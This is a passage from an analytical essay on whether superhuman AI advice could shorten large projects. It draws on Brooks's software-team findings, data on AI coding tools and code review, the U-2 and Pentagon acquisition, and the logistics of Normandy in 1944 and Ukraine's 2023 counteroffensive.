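| 10 teams of 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

If each pair that has to coordinate spends an hour a week on it, four teams of five have 708 hours a week left for work, compared with 420 for a single group of twenty. Splitting people into more teams eventually stops helping because there are more boundaries between teams to manage. Real projects also save less time than the figures in the table. Brooks observed that communication in an organization, unlike authority, can't follow a neat tree, which is why organizations with clear hierarchies still set up committees and task forces.

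### Measurements of team size

Brooks reports figures from Joel Aron, an IBM manager who studied nine large programming projects. Each programmer produced about 10,000 instructions a year when their work had very few interactions with other people's, 5,000 when it had some, and 1,500 when it had many. Programs with many interactions are probably harder to write even for one person, so coordination may explain only part of the difference.

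Open-source projects, which let outsiders inspect the code and offer changes, have since provided far more data. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) studied 58 of them, with more than 30,000 developers, and found that output per person fell as teams grew. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who noticed it in groups of workers. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports that the three researchers also mapped who had to edit someone else's code. They used the density of these connections as a rough measure of coordination, and the results suggested that rising coordination overhead was one cause of the decline.

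In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (2014), Sornette and colleagues had found the opposite, that output in open-source projects grew faster than the number of people producing it. Their title continues "1 + 1 = 2.5". If every doubling of a team multiplies output by 2.5, a team ten times as large produces about 21 times as much.

Much of this disagreement may come from different definitions of who belongs to a team. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), which compares the two studies, points out that an open-source project has no fixed staff. A core group may write up to 90 per cent of the code, while others contribute occasionally or only once, and some just follow the mailing list.

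Suppose ten regular programmers make 240 changes each in a year, and 90 visitors make one each. Counting everyone gives a team of 100 with about 25 changes per person, so the project appears far less productive per person than it was with only the ten regulars. Counting only the people active in a given week can make a larger team look more productive. If five people make two changes each in a quiet week, and ten people make four each just before a deadline, output quadruples while the team doubles, although the cause may be the deadline. Counting over a long period thus favours the result of Scholtes and colleagues, and counting over a short one favours Sornette's. The measure of output matters too, because a large team may divide the same amount of code into more, smaller changes.

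Later studies have not settled the question. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes one study in which GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors became more productive per person as they grew. In another, projects did better when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest. These findings suggest that larger teams don't always produce less per person, and that how people divide the work matters a great deal.

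### Faster writing and slower review

AI coding tools speed up one step of a project without adding people. Unlike an advice-only AI, they write the code themselves, but their use shows what happens to the people responsible for the next step.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 authored pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

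The tools probably caused only part of this rise. After accounting for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI caused a 1.46-fold increase, and some of their other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. In collections of code that the company created before 2022, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number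 that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Reviewers coped mainly by approving more changes without comment, so a smaller share received careful human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Changes that received comments took longer. Before the increase, 90% of them got through within about 63 hours of the first work on them. At the peak this took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took about 73.

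It is unclear whether quality suffered. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses faults that customers find months later and code that becomes hard to maintain.

Evidence on the same problem from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI projects from 224 organizations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most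 pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Reviewing AI-generated code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review, although He and colleagues found no increase at their company.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code ended up in finished software. They combined data on AI use with the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool in the study, which range from tools that complete lines automatically to agents that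 work alone.

| Measure | Level relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (numbered versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all.

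Their model has several stages, but a version with two equally important inputs shows what the number means. Let *a* be the amount of code and *h* the human effort at the later stages, with both equal to 1 before AI. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

output = ((*a*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If *a* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays at 1, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. With *a* at 2.8 and people doing twice as much at the later stages, output would be about 2.3 times its original level.

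Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling implies a similar limit. He allowed a third of the time for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing, so by Amdahl's law even instant coding would have made a project of his day only 1.2 times as fast.

Releases are an imperfect measure of developers' output, because some contain more improvements than others. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. Either many of the added apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

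### Designing the division of work in advance

A superhuman adviser could have written the specification in days, so Brooks would not have had to choose between a late specification and 150 idle programmers. The specification might also have been more consistent. Brooks thought that a good design has to come from one mind or a very few, and few people can keep track of all of a large system. He had seen this work on the System/360 hardware, where about ten designers decided how the machines would behave and other engineers worked out how to build them.

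Aron's figures give a very generous upper limit on the gain from dividing the work better. If an adviser could turn work with many interactions into work with very few, and if interactions explained the whole difference in output, each programmer would produce 6.7 times as much. The true gain would be much smaller for something like an operating system, because its parts all have to share one machine.

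Even a careful specification leaves questions open. When engineers made System/360 computers imitate the older IBM 1401, they found 30 side effects of supposedly invalid instructions that programmers had come to rely on. These side effects were unintended, but the new machines had to reproduce them. Engineers also telephoned the designers with many questions about what the specification meant, and the designers logged their answers and sent them to everyone each week. An AI adviser could answer 1,000 people immediately and consistently, but it would then be directing the work live, not just providing a written plan.

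The adviser could also take over some of the training. In the example of the late project, all three original programmers could then have worked through the third month, leaving the team of five with six person-months of work instead of seven. They would have finished after 4.2 months rather than 4.4. The gain is small because the newcomers would still have needed a month to learn the job.

### Changing the plan midway

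Some flaws in a design appear only when people try to build it. A superhuman AI's design would have fewer flaws, but customers could still change their minds about what they want once they have used the product.

At IBM, every OS/360 programmer had a workbook containing all the project's documents. Within six months it was about five feet thick, and the changes averaged 150 pages a day. Filing them took a significant part of everyone's time. An AI could instead send each programmer only the changes that affected his work, provided it knew about them. Brooks gives the example of a programmer who lets one function run more slowly because statistics show it is rarely used, while a colleague is designing a major part of the system that depends on the function's speed. Neither realizes that the plan has changed. An adviser with access to everybody's code might notice the conflict, but one that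 only answers questions would not learn of it unless somebody asked.

A good division of the work limits how far a change spreads. With four teams of five, a change inside one team's part affects five people. Changing the interface between two teams affects ten, and changing a definition that every team uses affects all 20. An adviser should therefore try to assign each of the parts most likely to change to a single team. The computer scientist David Parnas went further and proposed shielding programmers from the details of everyone else's work. Brooks agreed that this was sound design but thought relying on perfect interfaces would be disastrous, because people who can see other teams' work catch mistakes in it.

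Every change can cause further ones. Brooks estimated that fixing a fault in a finished program has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing another. If those new faults are equally risky to fix, each original fault takes between 1.25 and 2 repairs on average. He recommended grouping changes into numbered versions, each with a cutoff date after which new requests had to wait for the next version. A planner that could produce a better plan every night would also need to release its changes in batches, or people would spend their days adjusting to new plans.

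Sometimes the better plan divides the work differently, so people have to learn unfamiliar parts. Suppose that a new division would make a team 10 per cent more productive, but everyone would first have to spend a month learning instead of working. The team would need 11 months from the start of the change to catch up with what it would have done under the old division. If the project has less than 11 months left, the adviser should recommend keeping the old division.

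## The U-2, small teams and the length of weapons procurement

A small team can avoid the coordination costs of a project like OS/360. The usual example is the U-2, an American spy plane that first flew about eight months after President Dwight Eisenhower approved it. A major American weapon now takes 11 or 12 years to reach its first users. If any small team could work as fast as the U-2's did, a leader with a superhuman adviser could avoid most of the usual delays by giving the plan to a few dozen good engineers.

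### Eight months to the first flight

In the early 1950s the United States knew little about Soviet bombers and missiles, and wanted to photograph them from above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992) recount in the CIA's own history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, that the Air Force turned down a design for such a plane by Kelly Johnson of the manufacturer Lockheed. Some of its officials preferred a rival design with two engines, wheels and an armoured cockpit, because the whole Air Force could use it for different missions.

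Allen Donovan, an engineer on an Air Force advisory panel, thought the usual military standards made a plane worse for this job because they added weight, which kept it lower. A second engine would not save the pilot, because if one engine failed, the plane would sink to about 34,000 feet, where the Soviets were sure to shoot it down. Another group of scientists took Johnson's design to Eisenhower. He approved it on 24 November 1954 and put the CIA in charge, partly to keep the project out of the Defense Department's bureaucracy.

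Johnson began work within days at Lockheed's closed workshop in Burbank, California, known as the Skunk Works. According to a less heavily censored copy of the history, which the CIA released in 2013, he started with 25 engineers working 45 hours a week and ended with 81 people working 65. They had the first aircraft ready on 25 July 1955. On 1 August the test pilot accidentally took off while taxiing along a dry lakebed in Nevada. He made the first planned flight on 4 August, 253 days after Eisenhower's approval.

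The plane was not yet ready for spy missions. Its engine tended to cut out as it climbed above 57,000 feet, a problem that lasted until enough engines of a better model became available in the spring of 1956. The U-2 first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956, about 20 months after approval, which matched the scientists' estimate. Lockheed's final price for 20 aircraft was $18,977,597, well below the budget of $22.5 million, though the Air Force supplied the engines and the CIA paid separately for the cameras.

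### Where the time was saved

Johnson's team at Lockheed had been at work for three months when the company got a formal contract on 2 March 1955. A 1949 law let the head of the CIA spend money without the usual vouchers, so the agency could skip competitive bidding, and Eisenhower let it use $35 million from a reserve fund. To keep the work going before the contract, Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, mailed a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home (Richelson 2013, *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*).

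Bissell had his own staff for contracts, finance and security, and rarely needed another department's help. But the CIA and the Air Force argued for months about who would control the planes once they could fly. Eisenhower had to settle the dispute, and the two agencies signed their agreement only on 3 August, the day before the first planned flight. The dispute didn't delay the engineers because they were building the plane in the meantime.

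Johnson kept his engineers no more than 50 feet from the assembly line. When mechanics had trouble fitting a part, the engineers gathered them round a drafting table and pencilled the change on the drawing. They usually solved such problems in hours instead of days or weeks. Suppose that 40 problems hold up construction one after another. If each takes half a working day to solve, the total delay is 20 working days. If each has to pass through another office and takes a week, the delay is 200 working days.

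The team also reused existing tooling and equipment. Lockheed made most of the airframe with tooling from its F-104 fighter. According to the CIA history, only the wings and tail were new, but the aviation historian Chris Pocock doubts this because a change of engine also altered the rear fuselage. James Baker, the astronomer and lens designer responsible for the cameras, needed nearly a year to develop a new one, so he adapted an Air Force camera for the first flights.

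Other savings came from accepting danger. To reduce weight, Johnson designed the plane for much gentler manoeuvres than a combat aircraft and attached the tail with three bolts. Early models had no ejection seat. Three pilots died in crashes in 1956, and investigators suspected faults in the breathing and pressure equipment in several early accidents.

Johnson later set out his method in 14 rules. In Buteau's paraphrase, the programme manager should have broad authority and report to a division president or higher, and both the customer and the contractor should keep their project offices small. Sadki (2015) reproduces the last four rules in *Skunk Works*. They call for timely funding, daily contact between the two sides, strict limits on access by outsiders, and pay that doesn't depend on how many people someone supervises, since a manager could otherwise earn more by making the team bigger.

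People outside the small team did much of the work. The Air Force provided about half of the government personnel, took a leading part in choosing and training the pilots, and diverted engines from its own programmes. Shell developed a fuel that would not boil away at high altitude. The fuel needed ingredients that Shell normally used in its fly spray, and making enough for the U-2 caused a nationwide shortage of the spray.

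### Eleven years on the normal route

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes that together cost more than $2.4 trillion. It measures the time from a programme's start to initial operational capability, when at least some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months, and another 17 that had not were expected to take 149.

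These averages leave out programmes that never deliver. In late 2025, the Air Force's head of acquisition recommended cancelling the service's new control system for GPS satellites, which had spent 13 years in development and cost more than $7 billion. The Navy cut its new frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years. Unfinished programmes are also likely to finish later than scheduled, since eight had postponed tests or reviews in the past year without changing their final date.

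A weapon passes through roughly the following stages, although they overlap and people sometimes repeat them.

| Stage | Main activity | Common cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Thinking, and getting agreement | Officials fix detailed demands years before delivery |
| Budget | Estimating, then waiting for money | Congress votes on funds once a year |
| Competition and contract | Writing and comparing bids, with waits in between | Bidding and review follow set procedures |
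| Development | Designing and building prototypes | The technology isn't ready |
| Testing | Testing, then redesigning and rebuilding | Poor results and software faults |
| Production and first use | Building, and training crews | Earlier faults hold up the decision to produce in quantity |

GAO's averages cover the whole cycle, so they don't show how much of the 132 months each stage took. But faster thinking alone is unlikely to cut 132 months to the U-2's 20. By Amdahl's law, even instant thinking could achieve this 6.6-fold speed-up only if thinking took up at least 85 per cent of the schedule, which is hardly plausible when people also have to build and test prototypes and then equip the first units. Johnson saved time mainly by skipping steps or doing several at once. His plane was also simpler than many on GAO's list, and he had a design before the 20 months began. The U-2 reached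 the Soviet Union 26 months after Lockheed's proposal to the Air Force in May 1954.

Some of the delay comes from the order in which people make decisions. Legis1, summarizing another GAO report, explains that offices have to secure long-term money before military leaders fully understand what they need. The offices then have a reason to award large contracts quickly, because the money may otherwise go to another programme. An adviser could help military leaders understand the need sooner, but the offices would still have a reason to spend early.

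Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a faster route, intended to take no more than five years, for prototypes and for weapons that are nearly ready. GAO found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered it with immature technologies. The Army identified the critical technologies for its new infantry vehicle only after seven years, and several turned out to be immature. The F-15EX fighter, whose important technologies already worked, reached full-rate production within five years. This suggests that existing parts mattered at least as much to the U-2 as the size of its team, though there are too few programmes here to separate the two effects.

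A superhuman adviser could probably judge a technology's readiness much better than the Army did. It might also persuade officials to drop a demand that would take years to meet, as Donovan did with the second engine. Such advice could save far more time than writing the same requirement faster would.

### Replicator

In August 2023, with cheap drones already in heavy use in Ukraine, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to give American forces several thousand autonomous air, land and sea systems by August 2025. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, ran the programme. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon had allocated it about $500 million for fiscal year 2024.

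Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the armed forces had received hundreds of systems by the deadline, though the exact number is classified. Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that the programme's former director believed it was on track to meet its goal when he left a few months earlier. The two claims can both be true if the office chose and ordered the drones quickly but manufacturers had not yet made most of them, in which case units could not yet use those drones.

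Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the trouble to criticism in Congress and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. Johnson, by contrast, had a committed customer and money in advance. These explanations are plausible, but the delivery figures are classified, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from funding problems, unfinished designs or slow factories.

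Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. If so, it may have partly succeeded even with so few drones. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group had less than two years to deliver, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by WJBC, an Illinois radio station. The $54 billion in Defense One's title is more than 100 times Replicator's 2024 allocation, so money may no longer be the main obstacle. The group still has to find companies that can make the drones in quantity and units with time to learn to use them.

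### The reforms of November 2025

The Pentagon announced a much wider reform in November 2025. Its Acquisition Transformation Strategy would have officials manage related weapons as a group instead of one programme at a time, and fit the amount of testing to the size and type of programme. It would also replace the formal study in which officials compare solutions before choosing one. A separate order revised the process for setting requirements. Congress then changed the law to support the reform, including by putting more emphasis on commercial products.

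Several of these changes resemble Johnson's methods. Tailored testing could save months, and a manager in charge of a group of weapons might be able to drop a failing one earlier. But Johnson's project was an exception backed by a president, whereas the reform has to change the daily work of a very large organization. It also needs experienced staff, and most of the programmes GAO questioned said they weren't replacing the acquisition staff they had lost.

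In July 2026 GAO said the Pentagon was still putting the changes into effect. The average expected time to deliver a major weapon had risen to just over 12 years, but most of the data came from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is little evidence of how well the reform is working. Even a successful reform could not have produced a new aircraft yet. The Pentagon's record is discouraging, since GAO found that it had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim.

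### The same workshop without existing parts

The U-2 is famous because it succeeded, and the same is true of most projects people cite in favour of small teams. Suppose that 50 companies set up a workshop like Johnson's and ten of them produce something remarkable. If authors write only about those ten, readers will think the method nearly always works. Finding out whether it helps would require comparing all 50 with similar projects run in the ordinary way.

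Much of the published writing about the Skunk Works comes from people with a reason to praise it. Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* advertises a reputation for solving hard problems "quickly, quietly and affordably". Rich, who succeeded Johnson, credits him in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* with a leading role in more than 40 aircraft. *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works* names just three Skunk Works aircraft as the most iconic, and notes that competitors found the method difficult to copy. Johnson himself complained that people very seldom followed his formula. If he was right, other firms' failures may show only that they didn't follow it, but a method that hardly anyone manages to follow is still not much help to a leader.

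The A-12, the same workshop's successor to the U-2, is a fairer comparison. It had the same designer, customer and secrecy, but needed many new technologies to fly at more than three times the speed of sound. The CIA ordered it in January 1960 and first sent it on a mission in May 1967, more than seven years later. Officials spent part of that time deciding where to use it. The aircraft had seen little service when the government cancelled the programme in 1968 because the Air Force by then had the SR-71, a similar plane that Lockheed had developed from the A-12. The A-12 was an engineering success, but its small team could not invent new materials and engines as quickly as the workshop had built the U-2.

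Other projects achieved less. The Air Force abandoned Suntan, a hydrogen-fuelled spy plane, before Lockheed built one, and the workshop's D-21 reconnaissance drone failed on all four of its missions over China.

One of the U-2's cameras shows what can happen when thinking becomes faster but building and testing do not. In 1955 Baker designed a very long lens. He had written a computer program to trace rays of light through the glass, so calculations that would once have taken years took 16 days. Another company then built the camera, and engineers could not test it in flight until January 1957. They found that the aircraft's vibration made it very hard to aim, and shelved it. A superhuman designer might have predicted this, but only with good measurements of how the aircraft vibrated. The failure hardly affected the U-2 programme, because Baker had also designed a simpler camera that worked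 very well.

### From 20 aircraft to thousands

With superhuman advice, a small team might repeat the U-2's success more often and with fewer deaths. The best candidates are projects that need only a few copies of something, built mostly from existing parts. The leader must also be able to provide money immediately, protect the team from other departments and accept some failures. Such projects can matter a great deal. With only twenty aircraft, the U-2 became the most important source of intelligence on the Soviet Union as soon as it began flying there.

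The leader can't give every project these advantages. Eisenhower had time to settle one dispute between the CIA and the Air Force, but he could not have settled disputes over 100 programmes. Even the U-2 first flew with a weaker engine, because the Air Force needed all the better ones for another aircraft. A second secret project with equal priority would have competed with the U-2 for engines, test pilots and the best designers. An adviser could work out how to share these, but it could not make a factory produce more engines the following month.

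A large fleet also needs different methods and more people. Baker ground the difficult surfaces of the lenses for one of the early cameras and tested each lens himself. He could do this for a small fleet, but for thousands of planes somebody would have had to redesign the lens for a factory or train other people to grind it. The CIA's plan provided five Lockheed maintenance workers for each aircraft. At that rate, 20 aircraft need 100 workers, more than the 81 people on Johnson's team, and 1,000 aircraft need 5,000.

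A better design might reduce the need for maintenance, and cheap, expendable drones need much less of it than spy planes. But drone operators still need training, spare batteries and somewhere to send a drone that won't start. A country that wants thousands of drones in service therefore needs a large organization, even if 25 people and an AI can design the drone in a few weeks.

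## Supplying Normandy in 1944 and Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive

An army at war needs thousands of ordinary tasks to go right while an enemy tries to prevent them. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the small failures that add up in any such operation, and wrote that "the simplest thing is difficult". He gave the example of a traveller with two easy stages left before nightfall who finds no good horses at the next station, then meets hills, bad roads and darkness, and is glad to reach poor lodgings.

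Friction can ruin a timetable even if everyone agrees with the plan and tries to follow it. Suppose an attack depends on 20 tasks done one after another, each with a one in ten chance of running half an hour late. The average delay is an hour, and the chance that nothing runs late is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), so a planner who adds up the normal time for each task will usually be too optimistic. Clausewitz also counted danger, physical exertion and poor information as parts of a general friction. He thought only an army's own experience of war could reduce it.

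### The advance from Normandy

Much of an army's friction arises in logistics, the work of moving and supplying troops. Until the late nineteenth century, an army could carry all its ammunition and mainly had to find food and fodder, according to *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, a 2021 review on the blog Book and Sword. The Allied armies that landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944 needed petrol and shells, which they couldn't get from local farms.

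Allied planners drew up a timetable of how far the troops should have advanced by each date, and planned the ports, depots and transport needed to supply them there. They expected the armies to reach the river Seine about three months after the landing, pause to build up supplies, and approach the German border the following spring. The Germans held the Allies near the coast until late July. The Allies then broke out, reached the Seine in late August, slightly ahead of schedule, and kept going. By mid-September American troops were at the German border.

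In *War of the Accountants*, a chapter of his 1977 book *Supplying War*, the historian Martin van Creveld argues that the planners of this campaign were too cautious, and that commanders who improvised went further than the planners had thought feasible. He also found no very clear connection between how much preparation went into the great mobile campaigns and how well they turned out. *Could World War II Have Ended Sooner Than It Did* recounts that General George Patton, for instance, relied on aircraft to protect his army's flanks. Supply officers improvised too. Allied bombing had put most French railways out of action, so they set up the Red Ball Express, a round-the-clock trucking operation that HistoryNet's *Supply and Speed* calls ad hoc.

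Trucks deliver less as the front moves away, because each trip takes longer:

tons per day = trucks × load × distance each truck drives per day / (2 × distance to the front)

Suppose 1,000 trucks each carry five tons and drive 300 km a day. Counting return trips, they can deliver 7,500 tons a day to a front 100 km away, but only 1,875 tons to one 400 km away. If a division uses 600 tons a day, that is enough for 12 divisions at 100 km and three at 400 km. Borrowing another 1,000 trucks from units that have stopped fighting would raise the three to six. This is roughly how an army can beat its planners' estimates for a few weeks by improvising, until the trucks wear out or the idle units need them back.

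Ports were harder to improvise. The Germans held on to the main French ports on the Atlantic or wrecked them before surrendering. The Allies captured Antwerp nearly undamaged in early September, but German troops still controlled the river between the port and the sea, and the first supply convoy did not arrive until late November. By then Patton's tanks had run short of fuel and the advance had stopped before reaching the Rhine.

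Historians disagree about what the halt shows. *The deterioration in senior Allied command relationships in NW Europe 1944-45* places van Creveld among the critics who wrote in the 1970s and 1980s, but itself stresses that the Allies lacked the logistical base to pursue the Germans to the Rhine. Others blame an inflexible system for requesting supplies, or the decision to chase the German army instead of taking ports in Brittany. Defenders of the supreme commander, Dwight Eisenhower, argue that he was right to pause before his armies exhausted themselves. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the planners misjudged how far the armies could go in a month but were right that nobody could sustain several armies at the German border without a working port nearby.

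The improvisers also had plenty of practice and very generous supplies. Decker (2003) warned American officers in *Logistics and Patton's Third Army* that a future war would not give them the two or three years of trial and error in which their predecessors had learned logistics.

### Eight war games for one offensive

Ukraine had much less time in 2023, when it tried to break through Russian lines in the south and cut the land route to Crimea. But it had expert outside advice. American, British and Ukrainian officers tested the campaign in eight major tabletop war games, according to The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (2023). Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top commander, has said that the allied headquarters in Wiesbaden, Germany, also forecast his forces' needs and passed requests to Western capitals (Kyiv Independent, *Zaluzhnyi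 reveals role of Wiesbaden HQ in war effort*).

Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) give the fullest account of the plan in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI. They worked with Ukraine's General Staff and say their analysis isn't impartial. The plan called for 12 brigades. Three would keep Russian forces busy in the east, three armoured brigades would break the southern line, three mechanized ones would pass through the gap towards the town of Tokmak, and the last three would drive on to Melitopol, near the Sea of Azov. Speed mattered most, because Russia had 105,000 troops who could defend this route and a fast enough attack would meet only about 30 per cent of them before the rest arrived.

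| | Intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-April, if the Pentagon had had its way | Early June |
| Reach the village of Robotyne | Within 24 hours | 28 August, after 82 days |
| Isolate Tokmak | Within seven days | Not achieved |
| Reach the Sea of Azov | 60 to 90 days, in the best case | Not achieved |

By late November the Ukrainians had advanced about 19 km, according to The Washington Post's *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*.

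### What the new brigades had to do

An army crossing a defended minefield has to use several kinds of unit within a few minutes of one another. Artillery forces the defenders to take cover, and smoke shells hide the attackers. Engineers fire explosive lines across the mines and send in vehicles with ploughs. Tanks and infantry carriers follow in single file through lanes a few metres wide, and the infantry must get out and attack before the defenders recover. Even if each crew knows its own job well, the attack may fail if the crews haven't practised together. Soldiers call this practice collective training, as opposed to individual training in shooting or driving.

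The new brigades had little training or combat experience. Many of their soldiers had received five weeks of basic training in Britain and perhaps a month of collective training. Watling and colleagues think that a force needs about eight months to prepare for such an attack, including up to 18 weeks of individual training. A senior commander in the 47th Brigade, which helped to lead the attack, told The Washington Post that about 70 per cent of its soldiers had never been in combat. Ukraine had kept its experienced brigades at the front through the winter.

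Equipment caused further problems. A single brigade might have five kinds of armoured vehicle. Crews had often trained on vehicles from active Western units, then received older or modified ones that worked differently and usually came without manuals or spare parts. The 47th learned to drive its American Bradley fighting vehicles on smooth ground in Germany, then had to drive them through mud in Ukraine. Its soldiers brought their own drones to the training, but the trainers at first refused to include drones because the programme was already set.

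Small risks add up here as they did with the clearances in Oakland. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten vehicles in a lane has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down or being hit, and that one stopped vehicle blocks the rest. The lane then has a 0.60 probability of staying open, and a second lane raises the probability that at least one stays open to 0.84. Real defenders make the odds worse by aiming at the leading vehicle, but the example suggests why a few extra mine-clearing vehicles can matter more than many extra tanks.

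### The first two weeks

The assault in the south was supposed to begin on the night of 3 June. Troops who already held the front had not coordinated properly with the new arrivals. Some of the new arrivals came under fire from their own side or ran into Ukrainian obstacles. The assault began about three hours after the opening bombardment, when it was already light.

*Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) describes in detail one part of the offensive, at the ruined village of Novodarivka. On 4 June engineers blew two lanes, each six metres wide, through the mines. Tanks led the first column and churned up the wet ground, so several of the heavy trucks carrying the infantry got stuck and blocked the lane. Two Russian tanks then appeared and knocked out the column. The commander sent a second company down the other lane, where the ground was firmer. When more Russian tanks appeared, the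 drivers sped up, left the cleared path and hit mines, and every vehicle in the company was immobilized.

Some of the infantry reached the village on foot, and the Ukrainians eventually took it. They attacked the next position, near Rivnopil, differently. Two borrowed tanks and a smoke screen held the defenders' attention at the front, while a platoon opened fire from the east as if it were about to attack. Another platoon then rushed in from the west, where the Russians had thinned out their line. The defenders fled, and Ukrainian losses were light.

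After four days of failed attacks on the main route, Zaluzhny stopped the massed armoured assaults and sent soldiers forward on foot in groups of about ten. This saved lives and vehicles but was slow. Around Novodarivka and Rivnopil, each advance gained 700 to 1,200 metres and took three to five days. At that rate, crossing the roughly 30 km of Russian defences on the main route would have taken between 11 weeks and seven months, long enough for the Russians to bring up reserves and dig new lines.

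### Why the offensive failed

The people involved tended to blame somebody else. American officers told The Washington Post that the Ukrainians had scouted the minefields poorly and spread their forces too widely. Ukrainian officials replied that the Americans had not understood how drones had changed the battlefield, and had expected Ukraine to attack without air support.

The strength of the defences is the best-supported explanation. One captured Russian map showed more than 20,000 mines in an area about six kilometres square. Biddle argues in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* that attackers have struggled against deep, prepared defences for more than a century. They usually break through only if the defenders are badly placed, poorly supplied or unwilling to fight, as Russian troops were in parts of Ukraine in 2022. In *Ukraine has a breakthrough problem*, Posen (2023) also calls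 breaking through such defences one of the most daunting military tasks.

Lack of air power must have made the counteroffensive harder. Russian helicopters fired missiles at the stalled columns, and Ukraine had little to stop them. According to an analysis War on the Rocks published during the offensive, any army would have struggled without air superiority, a decisive advantage in artillery and enough breaching equipment. But Watling and colleagues doubt that anyone could have built an effective Ukrainian air force in the time available, so an adviser could only have planned to fight without one.

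Late equipment is a more disputed cause. Ukraine had the outline of a plan by September 2022, and its partners announced most of their pledges in January 2023. Some mine-clearing vehicles arrived only in August, and their crews needed two months to learn to use and maintain them. By then the offensive was over. The National Review opinion piece *The Myth That Ukraine Was Slow-Rolled By Biden* uses Biddle's analysis to argue that Western delay did not significantly hamper Ukraine. That may be true of tanks, but it is harder to defend for mine-clearing equipment, which was scarce from the start. Ukraine lost about 60 per cent of it in the first days.

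The allies also disagreed about where to attack. American officers wanted to concentrate on one southern route, while Ukraine split its forces between two southern routes and Bakhmut in the east. Ukraine's leaders were divided too, and President Volodymyr Zelensky backed the general who wanted more resources for Bakhmut. Concentrating the forces would probably have helped with ammunition, but Watling and colleagues doubt that more troops in the south would have changed much, because the narrow gaps limited how many companies could attack at once. Russia's experience that October supports their view. It sent four brigades in armoured columns against a short stretch of front at Avdiivka, lost heavily, and also switched to attacking on foot.

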